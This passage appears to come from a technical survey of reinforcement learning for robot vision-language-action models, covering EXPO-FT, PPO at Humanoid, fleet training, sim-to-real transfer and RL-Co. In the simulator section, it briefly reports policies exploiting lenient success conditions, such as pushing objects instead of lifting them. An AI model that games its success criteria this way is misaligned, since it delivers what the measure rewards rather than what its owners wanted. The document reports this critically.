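The four tasks were driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. Each took 400 to 1,000 episodes of practice. The original model was already fairly reliable on the charger and the Ethernet cable, and practice made the critical phase about three times as fast. (Elsewhere the paper gives the Ethernet improvement as a factor of two.) Success on the screw, the hardest task, rose from 20% to 65%.

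After practice, half of the robot's Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The original model touched the port, backed off and tried again, while the trained robot pushed the plug in with one fluid motion. If it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug, which none of the demonstrations showed. This is good evidence that robots can learn skills through practice that they can't learn by imitation.

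On the Ethernet task, removing the penalty for departing from the proposal reduced performance more than any other change tested. Replacing the RL token with an ordinary image encoder halved throughput, so the VLA's knowledge helped even though its weights never changed during practice.

### Why the critics score whole chunks

The critic that Xu and colleagues train scores chunks of *C* = 10 actions, with this update:

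$$Q(x_t, a_{t:t+C}) \;\leftarrow\; \sum_{k=0}^{C-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^C\, \mathbb{E}_{a'}\, Q(x_{t+C}, a')$$

As in *ALOE*, the final reward reaches early actions in fewer updates when each update spans more actions. With updates that span 10 actions, a 20-second critical phase at 50 actions a second takes 100 updates instead of 1,000.

Chunks also make good and bad movements easier to tell apart. An action that lasts a fiftieth of a second hardly matters by itself, because the next one can undo it. Suppose a crooked approach lasts ten such actions, or a fifth of a second, and lowers the chance of success by 0.1. A critic that scores the whole approach has to detect that difference, while one that scores each action separately has to detect differences of about 0.01, which its errors easily hide.

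Old recordings also stay valid, because the rewards in the sum followed the recorded chunk, whichever policy chose it. If a critic scored only the first action but still added up ten steps of reward, it would credit that action with the results of nine later actions that the current policy might never choose.

Carrying out actions in chunks makes the robot slower to react, because it doesn't look at the scene again until it has finished the chunk. Dong and colleagues, whose robot takes ten actions a second, found that looking again after every 4 or 8 actions worked about equally well, but waiting for 16 actions, or 1.6 seconds, was worse.

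In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a version that scored single actions couldn't reliably match even the original VLA. This version also lacked the RL token, because the VLA is too slow to run 50 times a second, so the result probably overstates the effect of chunks alone.

### EXPO-FT: bounded edits and a model that learns

A frozen VLA makes the same proposals at the end of practice as at the start. In EXPO-FT, Dong and colleagues edit the proposals and also train the VLA that makes them. For every decision, the software goes through three steps:

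1. π0.5 proposes eight chunks $a_i$ from eight draws of noise.
2. A small edit network adds a correction $\hat a_i$ to each one. No number in the correction can be larger than β, which is between 0.05 and 0.2 depending on the task.
3. The critic scores all sixteen candidates, edited and unedited, and the robot carries out the best:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \{a_i,\; a_i + \hat a_i\}} Q(o,a)$$

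The edit network learns to increase $Q(o, a + \hat a)$, with an entropy term as in HIL-SERL. The VLA learns to imitate the actions the robot carried out, using its usual flow-matching loss. Training the VLA therefore requires neither action probabilities nor gradients from the critic.

The limit β applies to each edit separately, so edits can add up as the VLA learns from them. Suppose the ideal movement is 0.3 away from the VLA's proposal and β is 0.1. At first, an edit can take the robot only a third of the way there, and if the VLA were frozen, the robot would never get further. Once the VLA has learned to imitate the edited movement, its proposals start 0.1 closer to the ideal, and the next edits can bring the robot closer still.

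Picking the best of sixteen candidates makes the overestimates described in the previous section more likely. To reduce them, EXPO-FT trains ten critics and, for each update, uses the lower estimate from two chosen at random. Practice then corrects the overestimates that remain.

As earlier sections reported, with human corrections and an average of 19.1 minutes of online data, success on eight tasks rose from an average of 20.5 in 30 trials to 30 in 30 on every task. The failure rate on any one task could still be almost 10%, but 240 straight successes across all eight suggest an average failure rate of at most a little over 1%.

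In further tests on one or two of the tasks, the robot didn't reach 30 out of 30 within the same practice time when the VLA stayed frozen. Surprisingly, it did reach that score using a VLA with random initial weights, though it needed more practice. Pre-training may therefore save time without being essential when the robot has demonstrations and corrections for a single task.

The whole VLA may not need to change either. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, repeated EXPO-FT but trained only one of the 36 layers in π0.5 (18 in the backbone and 18 in the action expert). On five simulated tasks, training a late layer of the action expert worked about as well as training all the layers. On three real precision tasks, it succeeded in all 30 trials of each task, the same as full training.

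On one simulated task, the choice of layer mattered much more in the backbone, where final success ranged from 49% to 93%, than in the action expert, where it ranged from 88% to 95%. Jia and colleagues also ran the VLA without the edit network and critic, and its success rate had still risen on all five tasks, so the improvement was not confined to those two components. A layer of the action expert holds well under 1% of the model's weights, so most of the 53 gigabytes of training memory may be unnecessary, although the robot still has to run the whole network to act.

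### PPO on the whole model

Humanoid trains its VLA with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. PPO compares how probable an action is under the current policy and under the policy that chose it:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}$$

*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the loss in its usual form, where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage:

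$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big(\min\big(\rho \hat A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A\big)\Big)$$

For a good action, the loss falls as ρ rises, but only until ρ reaches 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, making the action more than 20% more probable before the robot collects new data does not lower the loss further. This keeps any one batch of episodes from changing the policy too much.

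**Making the probability computable.** A flow-matching model gives no probability, so Humanoid adds noise to one randomly chosen generating step. That step then has a known probability, like the steps of the diffusion policy in *FDPP*. If its bell curve has centre $\mu_\theta$ and width *s*, and the draw is *X*, the ratio follows from

$$\log \rho = \frac{\|X - \mu_{\text{old}}\|^2 - \|X - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2s^2}$$

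For example, with a single number and *s* = 0.1, a draw might land 0.1 above the centre and lead to a success. If training then moves the centre up by 0.02, log ρ is (0.01 − 0.0064)/0.02 = 0.18, and ρ is about 1.2. The policy therefore reaches the limit after shifting by only a fifth of the noise's width.

The same noise makes the robot explore. Humanoid sets the noise as high as it can without visibly harming the robot's performance, and adds none in the last generation step so that the arms don't jitter. Humanoid also trains a full-sized critic, which starts as a copy of the imitation-trained model. In the company's simulator tests, methods without a critic needed far more attempts.

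The robots choose their actions on small onboard computers, while training runs on data-centre GPUs. These chips round numbers differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities. The formula for log ρ adds up differences over every number in a chunk of 60 actions, so the discrepancies accumulate. Before any training on a new batch, ρ should be exactly 1, but it wasn't when calculated from the probabilities the robots reported, and learning slowed. Humanoid now recalculates the old probabilities on the training GPUs. With this correction, training in a fast 16-bit format kept pace with a run in 32-bit precision.

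**The drifting arm.** The section on feedback described how the idle arm drifted because the reward didn't cover the opening part of each chunk, which has to repeat movements already under way. The errors built up because each chunk started from the previous chunk's faulty copy. The cure is an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda_V \mathcal{L}_V + \lambda_{\text{pref}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}$$

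$\mathcal{L}_V$ trains the critic. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}$ is the ordinary imitation loss, applied only to the opening part of each chunk, regardless of reward. With this term, the arm stayed in place.

**Raising the speed in steps.** If a robot plays back the same movements faster, the arm starts to pull away before the gripper has had time to close. Humanoid therefore raises the speed gradually during training. In one run, the average reward was about 0.8 at normal speed. It fell to 0.4 when the engineers went to 1.25 times normal speed, then climbed back as the robot learned the new timing. The reward fell and recovered again when they went to 1.5 times normal speed. The original policy did so badly at 1.5 times normal speed that training probably couldn't have fixed it if they had gone straight there.

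Gradual acceleration also leads the robot to behaviour that small random noise would rarely find. *ExToken* (2026) reports that variety among attempts matters more for efficient learning than their number.

### Three tasks at Humanoid

Humanoid reports results for three tasks, each after several days of practice around the clock.

| Task | Practice | Successful completions per hour | Success rate |
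|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel rings from a bin to a conveyor | About 5 days | 291 to 412 rings | 60% to 67% of grasps |
| Handing a bottle to a person | About 3 days | Up 85% | 80% to 98% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | About 4 days | 122 to 279 totes | 77.6% to 98.9% |

On the ring task, the robot practised only the picking, and its transfers to the conveyor still worked at the higher speed. A third of grasps failed even after training, so most of the improvement came from moving faster. The tote result is the most impressive. The trained policy would fail about 3 times an hour, compared with about 35 for the original, while lifting more than twice as many totes. That is still well short of the company's target of 99.9% success, which at that pace would mean one failure every three or four hours.

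During training, the company's robot runs the original policy in about a tenth of the episodes, so that engineers can compare it with the policy being trained under the same conditions. Other groups could copy this precaution. In one run, the reward of the policy being trained rose from 0.6 to 0.75, but the original policy's reward rose just as much because something in the surroundings had made the task easier.

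Humanoid is describing its own product, and on the real robots it compares PPO only with its own imitation-trained policies. Its results show that PPO can greatly improve a VLA on hardware, but not that another method would have done worse. PPO also needed several days of practice, far more than EXPO-FT's 19 minutes, even allowing for what that figure leaves out. EXPO-FT keeps learning from old episodes, which PPO discards after a few updates.

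### Practice with a fleet

*SOP*, published in January 2026, describes the system around the learning algorithm. Up to ten two-armed robots send their episodes to a shared server, which trains one policy for all of them and returns new weights within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot switches to the new weights between episodes, so the policy never changes during an attempt. The server mixes the new episodes with older demonstrations, and uses more of the new ones for tasks where the policy's predictions are still poor.

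The researchers ran this system with two existing methods, HG-DAgger and RECAP, for three hours on shelf restocking, laundry and box assembly. Both did better than when trained in separate rounds. HG-DAgger reached success rates of 94%, 96% and 98% with a single policy for all three kinds of task. It beat RECAP by the widest margin on restocking, where the robot handles hundreds of different products and a value function has to evaluate situations involving all of them. HG-DAgger copies corrections and ignores rewards, so this fleet's best result supports timely human correction more than reinforcement learning.

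A smaller test started from a policy trained on half of the demonstrations. Adding 80 hours of demonstrations raised success at restocking from about 57% to 61%, but three hours of practice with corrections raised it to 80%. The practice helped more because people corrected the policy's own mistakes.

More robots shortened the wait but used more robot time:

| Robots | Time to reach 80% success | Total robot time | Success after 3 hours |
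|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 minutes | 2.9 hours | 80.5% |
| 2 | 127 minutes | 4.2 hours | 88.7% |
| 4 | 72 minutes | 4.8 hours | 92.5% |

Four robots were thus 2.4 times as fast as one, which is useful but less than the "near-linear" scaling that *SOP* describes. Its throughput figures leave out the time people spend on resets and count every finished episode, including failures, whereas Humanoid and Xu and colleagues count only successes.

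### Why the papers disagree

PPO barely improved on supervised fine-tuning in the experiments of Amin and colleagues, but it worked well at Humanoid. Much of the difference probably comes from the training data. Amin and colleagues trained PPO on the recordings they had collected for RECAP, which came from people and several earlier policies. The current policy can act very differently from the people and policies that produced those recordings, which makes PPO's probability ratio unreliable. Humanoid collected fresh episodes with a recent copy of the policy.

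Amin and colleagues also approximated the probabilities that PPO uses from the model's error at a single generating step, whereas Humanoid adds noise that makes the probability of each step exact. The trouble with mismatched chips suggests that PPO is sensitive to errors in these probabilities. Comparing the two papers can't separate these causes, but their results don't contradict each other. PPO looks like a poor choice for learning from old recordings but a workable one for a robot that can practise for days.

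DSRL and HIL-SERL also fare very differently from paper to paper.

| Who ran the test | DSRL | Small network trained from scratch, with human corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, twelve tasks | – | 100% (HIL-SERL) |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues, cube in a bowl | 9 in 10, up from 2 in 10 | 0 in 10 (similar to HIL-SERL) |
| Xu and colleagues, Ethernet cable | As reliable as RL Token, but slower | Failed to learn (HIL-SERL) |
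| Dong and colleagues, four tasks | 76 in 120, against 75 for SFT | 22 in 120 (HIL-SERL) |

Practice time partly explains HIL-SERL's results. Its developers trained it for at least an hour on every task, while Wagenmaker and colleagues stopped after about 40 episodes, and Dong and colleagues after 14 to 18 minutes of data. When Dong and colleagues gave it more practice on two tasks, its successes rose from 0 to 27 out of 30 at picking up a cube, and from 1 to 13 out of 30 at the pool shot. They also let the objects start in a wider range of places, which is harder for a network that has not been trained on any other task.

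Xu and colleagues attribute HIL-SERL's failure to their own setup. Their robot took 50 actions a second, compared with 10 in the original HIL-SERL setup, so a critic that evaluates one action at a time had to cover five times as many steps. They also left out the boundary that had kept the original robot's exploration close to its target. Lack of familiarity with HIL-SERL probably wasn't the cause, since Charles Xu and Sergey Levine worked on both HIL-SERL and RL Token.

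The results for DSRL are harder to reconcile. It practised for about 10,000 steps both in its developers' tests with π0 and in most of Dong and colleagues' tests, so practice time doesn't explain the difference. Dong and colleagues point to its dependence on movements that the frozen model can already produce, which is consistent with the tasks. π0 could presumably already switch on the toaster but did so too rarely, whereas fitting a flower stem into a bottle may need more precision than any choice of noise can provide. DSRL also can't learn from human corrections, which EXPO-FT received in the same comparison.

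In each of these papers, the researchers ran the rival methods themselves, on their own tasks. They had a strong incentive to tune their own method carefully, and robot time is too expensive to tune every rival as thoroughly. RL Token and EXPO-FT report some of the quickest improvements, but neither paper compares its method with the other's.

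## Training in a physics simulator

A physics simulator is a program that computes how a robot and the objects around it will move, given their shapes, masses and friction. Training in a simulator needs no operator and doesn't wear out motors or break objects, so developers can run thousands of episodes for a single update of the policy. The policy then has to work on a physical robot, whose motors, cameras and surroundings never exactly match the simulation.

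### What a simulator offers

Simulators save time mostly by running many copies of a scene at once. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 256 copies for one task. Even at real-time speed, 256 copies would take about 38 minutes to simulate the 160 hours of box assembly described in the section on costs, if a simulator could model the cardboard well enough. Simulators can also run faster than real time. *Sim2Real Robot Learning* (Guanya Shi, 2026) shows a control policy that finished training in 18 seconds on a 2020 laptop.

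Resets are exact and take no labour. The simulator stores the position and speed of everything in the scene, so it can reload the same starting state as often as training requires. It can also begin an episode halfway through a task, for instance with a peg above its hole.

The stored positions also supply the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a drawer as open once its sliding joint has moved through about 90% of its range. A simulated collision uses only computing time, so SafeVLA could let its robot learn from breaking safety rules.

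### One training loop

Group-based methods make the most of exact resets, because they compare many attempts from the same start. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe an especially simple one, RIPT-VLA:

1. Draw a starting scene and its instruction from a stored list. The scenes usually come from the first moments of the demonstrations.
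2. Load the scene *K* times and let the policy attempt the task each time. The policy samples its actions at random, so the attempts differ.
3. Give each attempt a reward $R_k$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and compare it with the average of the others:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} R_j$$

4. If all *K* attempts succeeded or all failed, every advantage is zero. Discard the group and draw another scene, until the batch is full.
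5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped loss, then start again with the new policy.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 2/7, or −0.29. Like GRPO, this method needs no critic. Its advantages are 8/7 times the GRPO advantages given in the section on costs, so the two methods update the policy in the same direction.

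Discarding groups is practical only in a simulator. If the policy succeeds 97% of the time from every starting state, 78% of groups of eight attempts contain no failure and are discarded. Filling a batch with 24 useful groups then takes about 890 attempts, but training uses only 192 of them. The extra attempts are worthwhile because discarding groups raised average success over six benchmarks from 90.2% to 93.5%.

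The loop also needs a probability for each action. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, predicts one best value for each number in an action chunk, so Tan and colleagues added a small network that estimates how widely the actions should spread around that value. This turns the prediction into a distribution.

On physical robots, random differences in starting conditions affect the advantage, as the section on costs showed. Tan and colleagues measured this effect by randomly shifting the objects between attempts in the same group. Shifts with a standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres, about as much as starting positions already vary in the benchmark, did no harm. Results worsened only beyond about 5 centimetres, and even at 17.5 centimetres the trained policy did much better than the one it started from. A careful person can put a cup back within 2.5 centimetres of its original position, so group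 comparisons may suit hardware better than the formula suggests. However, the test used rigid objects, and the shape of a crumpled shirt can vary far more between attempts than the position of a cup.

Computing becomes the new bottleneck, because the simulator and the policy each sit idle while the other works. Zang and colleagues split the parallel simulations into two halves, so that one half runs while the policy computes actions for the other. Together with a better division of the GPUs, this made training in the ManiSkill simulator 1.61 to 1.88 times as fast as using separate GPUs for each job.

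### Results on simulated benchmarks

Four projects have trained VLAs this way on shared benchmarks. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO. πRL, from Chen and colleagues, handles flow-matching models. RLinf-VLA is a software framework that supports PPO and GRPO. RIPT-VLA, described above, has also been tried on QueST, a model with only 20 million parameters. LIBERO, the main benchmark, has several suites of household tasks for one arm, and RoboTwin has tasks for two arms.

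| Method | Starting model | Simulated tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVLA-RL | OpenVLA-OFT, one demonstration per task | LIBERO's long tasks | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| πRL | π0, few demonstrations | Four LIBERO suites | 57.6% | 97.6% |
| πRL | π0.5, few demonstrations | Four LIBERO suites | 77.1% | 98.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | QueST, 50 demonstrations per task | Four LIBERO suites | 82.7% | 93.6% |
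| RIPT-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT, 50 demonstrations per task | Four LIBERO suites | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| RLinf-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT | All 130 LIBERO tasks, one model | 42.1% | 98.11% |
| RLinf-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT | Six RoboTwin tasks, one model each | 24.5% | 84.63% |

The weakest starting models gain the most from reinforcement learning. With all the demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning alone brings π0 to 94.2% on LIBERO and OpenVLA-OFT to 86.5% on the long tasks. Reinforcement learning brought them three to five points higher without most of the demonstrations. Where supervised training had already reached 96.7%, RIPT-VLA had about 16 fewer failures in 2,000 attempts, which could be chance.

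RoboTwin leaves more room for improvement. Zang and colleagues trained on six tasks, using 1,000 randomised scenes per task, and tested on 128 new ones. The success rate rose from 3% to 70% for lifting a pot and from 10% to 96% for hitting a block with a hammer. SimpleVLA-RL averaged 72.2% on the same six tasks.

RIPT-VLA reports that QueST, which had learned a task from 50 demonstrations in one scene, succeeded only 3.5% of the time after one demonstration in a new scene. Fifteen updates then raised success to 97.2% on the best of five such tasks. Each update used 160 attempts, so the run used 2,400, not counting the groups of attempts that the method discarded. On a physical robot, 2,400 attempts would take 60 hours at half a minute per attempt and a minute per reset. Adapting to a different goal in a familiar scene was harder. Success averaged 59.7% after three demonstrations and practice,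 up from 0.7%.

To train on many tasks at once, QueST needed 2,880 attempts per update, three times as many as Amin and colleagues used in a whole round of box assembly. These methods would be impractical on physical robots in their present form.

A critic helps even in a simulator, where it is easy to run many attempts. On 25 ManiSkill tasks, Zang and colleagues raised OpenVLA's success rate from 54% to 96% with PPO, which uses a critic, and to 84% with GRPO, which doesn't. PPO was also steadier, and they found that it learned better when its critic valued each action in a chunk separately. Xu and colleagues needed a critic that scores whole chunks, but their critic learned from old recordings of a few hundred episodes, so the difference may just reflect how much fresh data each group had.

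Robots can also learn new behaviour by practising in a simulator. Li and colleagues saw a robot learn to push an object into place, although all the demonstrations had shown it grasping and carrying the object. They call this a "pushcut". Pushing is quick and counts as success on the benchmark, but it might not be acceptable to an owner who wanted the object lifted to keep a tablecloth clean.

### What a near-perfect score leaves open

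A policy that scores 98% on LIBERO has trained on the same tasks and objects in the same simulator, and the test changes little besides the starting positions. When Chen and colleagues tested a trained π0.5 on a different set of simulated tasks, it succeeded in 90% of attempts under familiar conditions, but only 70% when the scene looked different, 55% after changes that affected the movements and 36% after changes in meaning, such as unfamiliar objects or instructions. OpenVLA-OFT likewise fell from 98% to 77% on ManiSkill variations it hadn't trained on. Both models still did well above their starting versions, so some of what they learned generalised, but much less than the high scores under familiar conditions suggest.

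The success condition is lenient too. Zang and colleagues train the policy to meet it once in each attempt, regardless of what happens afterwards, so a robot could set a cup on a plate, knock it off with the same sweep of the arm, and still succeed. The score also doesn't measure how hard the robot pressed or what it bumped into on the way.

A high score in simulation may not mean more success on hardware. Zang and colleagues tested OpenVLA on closing a physical drawer. The model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts after supervised fine-tuning and in 8 of 10 after further training in simulation. The further training did make its motion more direct, because it stopped rotating the gripper before pushing, a habit it had copied from the operators. Ten trials per version are too few to rule out a moderate improvement in reliability.

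### Why simulated practice can fail on hardware

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the sim-to-real gap as the mismatch between two rules for what happens next:

$$x^{\text{sim}}_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(x_t, u_t, e), \qquad x^{\text{real}}_{t+1} = f_{\text{real}}(x_t, u_t)$$

Here *x* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, *u* is the command, and *e* is the simulator's settings, such as masses and friction. Guanya Shi distinguishes errors in *e*, which better settings can correct, from effects that $f_{\text{sim}}$ leaves out.

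Errors in friction are mostly of the first kind. Two fingers that each press with a force *N* can hold a weight of up to 2μ*N*, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the simulator sets μ to 0.5, a robot that presses with 10 newtons can lift an 800-gram bottle with some margin. If the real μ is 0.3, the same grip can hold only about 600 grams, so the bottle slips. Training makes such errors more likely to matter, because a policy that practises until it succeeds in the simulator may come to rely on the grip that works there.

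Contact is harder to simulate accurately. Simulators usually replace an object's surface with simpler shapes, because exact surfaces take too long to compute. Shi, Chen and colleagues use convex pieces, which have no dents or holes, and acknowledge that the simulation misses small contacts as a result. This hardly affects pushing a cube, but it matters for inserting a plug into a socket, which involves almost entirely small contacts.

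The simulator in that study handles only rigid bodies, so no value of *e* will make it simulate how cloth, cables and cardboard bend. Better simulators model soft materials, but they need many more settings, such as stiffness along and across the weave, which differ from one shirt to the next.

Another cause is that rendered wood, shadows and reflections look different from real ones. A policy may have learned to find the drawer by a shade of brown that appears only in the simulator.

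The last common cause is delay. Many training programs pause the simulated world while the network computes, but real objects keep moving. The model of Amin and colleagues takes 100 to 150 milliseconds to make a decision, and in that time an object on a conveyor moving at half a metre per second travels 5 to 7.5 centimetres.

### Narrowing the gap

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings from one episode to the next, so that the policy has to work for all of them:

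$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{e}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\, e}\big(\textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big)\Big)$$

Engineers randomise the simulator's colours, lighting, masses, friction and delays. If the policy copes with a wide enough range, the real world may fall within it. But this also makes the policy more cautious. A robot that has to lift the 800-gram bottle even when μ is 0.2 must press with 20 newtons, which could crush a soft bottle that 10 newtons would have held safely.

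A policy can avoid some of this caution by working out the settings while it runs. Guanya Shi describes the usual method, which first trains a teacher policy that receives *e* as an input. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only what a real robot can sense, such as the recent history of its joint angles, which can show that a leg has just slipped. In a simpler variant, only the critic sees the hidden settings, which works because the robot doesn't need the critic after training.

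Calibration makes the simulator more like the robot. Shi, Chen and colleagues recorded one movement of a real Franka arm, replayed its commands in the simulator, and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated path was within about 2 centimetres of the real one. Where a simulator omits an effect, engineers can train a small network on real measurements to model it. Guanya Shi gives the example of networks that predict how the real motors in a robot's leg respond.

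Engineers can also rebuild a whole real scene in the simulator from measurements. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes a two-armed packing task in which the company ran the same recorded commands, without feedback, in the real scene and the simulated one. The movements and outcomes matched closely. This is a demanding test because small errors can build up when nothing corrects them, but the company was demonstrating its own system.

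Appearance alone doesn't explain the gap. Shi, Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 to put objects in a bowl using only simulated data, and it succeeded in 6.3% of attempts on the physical arm. When they trained it with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds in random combinations, its success rate was still only 10.9%. The same model reached 71.9% after supervised training on 50 real demonstrations. Other groups have had more success with direct transfer, given enough variety and scale, so these low figures describe one modest simulator, which took about a working day to build. That is probably closer to what most laboratories can manage.

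### Training on simulated and real data together

That study's main proposal, RL-Co, keeps the modest simulator and adds real demonstrations to every stage of training. It has two stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones. A program makes the simulated demonstrations by replaying real ones in the simulator and adapting them to new object positions.
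2. Reinforcement learning in the simulator, with an imitation loss on the real demonstrations added to every update:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}})$$

The first term trains the policy to succeed in the simulator, and the second keeps it from gradually losing its ability to act on real images.

The researchers tested it on a physical Franka arm with four tasks.

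| Training | OpenVLA, average of four tasks | π0.5, average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations, imitation only | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| RL-Co | 64.0% | 66.1% |

RL-Co's headline gains of 24 and 20 points are over imitation on the same mixed data, so they measure what reinforcement learning adds once simulated demonstrations are in use. Over imitation on real demonstrations alone, the gains are 55 and 39 points, and more than half of OpenVLA's gain came from the simulated demonstrations.

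The averages give each task equal weight, although the two drawer tasks had only 20 trials per method and the other two had 60 or more. For π0.5, opening the drawer accounts for two thirds of the average gain. It succeeded in 13 of 20 trials instead of 2, a difference too large to be chance. The other three tasks improved by between 5 and 12.5 points, and none of these gains is convincing by itself. OpenVLA improved more evenly across tasks. All the results come from one trained policy per condition, so a lucky training run could also have contributed to the gains.

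The researchers also tested whether better simulated demonstrations would work as well as RL-Co on the drawer task. They generated the demonstrations with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, roughly matched the amount of simulated experience, and trained π0.5 to imitate them. Success rose from 10% to 20%, compared with 65% for RL-Co. The policy trained with RL-Co evidently gained from practising and correcting its own mistakes, which fits the first section's argument about compounding errors.

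When the researchers skipped the first stage, the policy almost never succeeded in the simulator, even after several million steps of the second, so there were almost no successes to reinforce. Removing the real demonstrations from the second stage also substantially lowered success on the physical robot.

RL-Co required little extra work. One person built a simulator for all four tasks in about a day. For the drawer, reinforcement learning took 9.4 hours on two H100s, or about $57 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. With 20 real demonstrations, RL-Co did better than imitation with 200, which took about two working days to record.

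Precise work remains difficult. In another test, the robot had to put a 2-centimetre square peg into a 2.25-centimetre hole, and RL-Co raised success from 32.5% to 42.5%. The peg has 1.25 millimetres of clearance on each side, but the calibrated simulator's predictions of where a command moves the arm could be off by 2 centimetres. The policy can use visual feedback to correct some of this error, but evidently not all of it.

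### Why walking came first

Legged robots trained in simulators could walk on real rough ground years before VLAs trained in simulators could handle real kitchen objects. One reason is the reward, which Guanya Shi notes is fairly simple to define for walking but hard to define for skilled work with the hands. A few lines of code can reward a walking robot for moving at the requested speed and staying upright, but nobody has an equally short formula for how well a shirt is folded.

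Walking is also easier to simulate than handling objects. A walking robot mostly touches the ground, and its makers know the mass and shape of its parts, so randomising friction and terrain covers much of what it will meet. A household robot touches thousands of objects, and each needs its own model. Many walking policies also use only joint angles and motion sensors, so they don't need the simulator to produce realistic images. And a walking robot can often correct a badly placed foot with its next step, whereas a robot that grips a cup badly may drop it.

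Manipulation had early successes too, such as the robot hand that OpenAI trained in randomised simulations. Recent work avoids the reward problem by having the simulated robot follow a person's recorded movements. The recording provides the intended action, and simulation is used to find motions that are physically possible for the robot. Guanya Shi's lecture shows real robot hands replaying such motions to pick up a cup, turn a light bulb and unplug a charger. Because the hands replay the motions without feedback, these demonstrations show that the simulated physics was close enough for those motions, but they don't yet show that a policy can adapt when the cup is somewhere else.

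### The dispute over simulators

Researchers disagree about whether simulators will become the main place to train robots. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is confident that they will. He argues that language models first learned by imitation, then became far more reliable through reinforcement learning in artificial environments, which now uses most of their training compute. Robot models that learn by imitation have the same reliability problem, he says, and people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. He therefore expects developers to copy real scenes into traditional physics simulators, let the models practise there and return them to the real world.

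The comparison with language models is weakest on the environment. A language model that practises programming runs real programs, and code that passes a test in training will pass the same test anywhere. A robot that practises on a simulated drawer has only a model of a drawer, so what works in training may fail on a real one. World Labs agrees with Vedder about rebuilding real scenes but says a traditional simulator isn't enough to do so consistently, so it uses a learned generative model.

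The company Humanoid trains its robots on real hardware because grippers, objects and their contacts are hard to simulate accurately for many workplaces, and because it wants the robots to keep learning after delivery with the same training loop. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, also observes that building a simulator that captures what determines success takes a lot of labour. But a simulator may not have to be accurate to be useful. Shi, Chen and colleagues got large gains from a rough one, at least for rigid objects on a table.

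Humanoid develops its methods in simulated copies of its workplaces, where its policies now routinely reach 100% success. In its published comparison, the reward on the real robot has so far risen along the same curve as in simulation, and the company infers that more training time on the real robot will bring it to 100% too. That inference is risky because the last few failures on a factory floor may come from bent parts, dirty lenses and other things missing from the simulator, and a simulated curve can't measure how often those occur.

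In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence objects to substitutes for real data, including simulation, videos of people and hand-held grippers. He argues that a substitute helps only as far as the model treats it like real data. More capable models are better at telling the two apart, so substitutes help less as models improve. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes information it needs. He concludes that substitute data can supplement real data but can't replace it.

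The weak step in the argument is the assumption that a model can't learn about reality from a simulator if it can tell the two apart. A reader of the essay replied that tennis players acquire most of their skill in drills, even though they know drills aren't matches, and that the useful question is how much real play they need. RL-Co supports this reply, since π0.5 improved even though it could surely distinguish the simulator's crude images from real ones. However, RL-Co failed without real demonstrations, which supports Levine's conclusion.

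Levine's alternative is for robots to learn from experience they collect on the job. He told Patel in 2025 that this can start once robots are competent enough to be useful, which could be very soon if the first jobs are narrow. It requires customers who will accept a robot before it is reliable. A simulator may be most valuable at that stage, since it can improve a weak policy until a customer will accept it.

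So far, the best success rates on physical robots have come from practice on physical robots. RL-Co's policies average about 65% on simple table-top tasks, while Humanoid's robots lift totes with 98.9% success and EXPO-FT succeeded in all 240 of its test trials. These results aren't directly comparable, because the starting models, the tasks and the amount of human help all differ. A single training run can also use both kinds of practice. Humanoid's training server accepts episodes from robots and simulators at the same time, and the company says it wants to explore whether mixing them reduces the practice its robots need.

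## Training inside a learned world model

A world model is a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after a given series of actions. A policy can train on these predictions: it outputs a movement, the network generates the video frames that should follow, and the policy responds to them as if they were camera images. SafeDojo, described in the section on safety, trains its policy this way to avoid real collisions. The method could also turn a few dozen real attempts into hundreds of generated ones, without anyone building a scene for a physics simulator.

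### From recordings to imagined episodes

Most of these world models start as ordinary video generators. Developers train them further on recordings from many robots, and then on recordings of the task, with the robot's actions as an extra input. The training often uses flow matching, which many policies also use to turn noise into actions, given the frames. The world model instead turns noise into future frames, given the actions.

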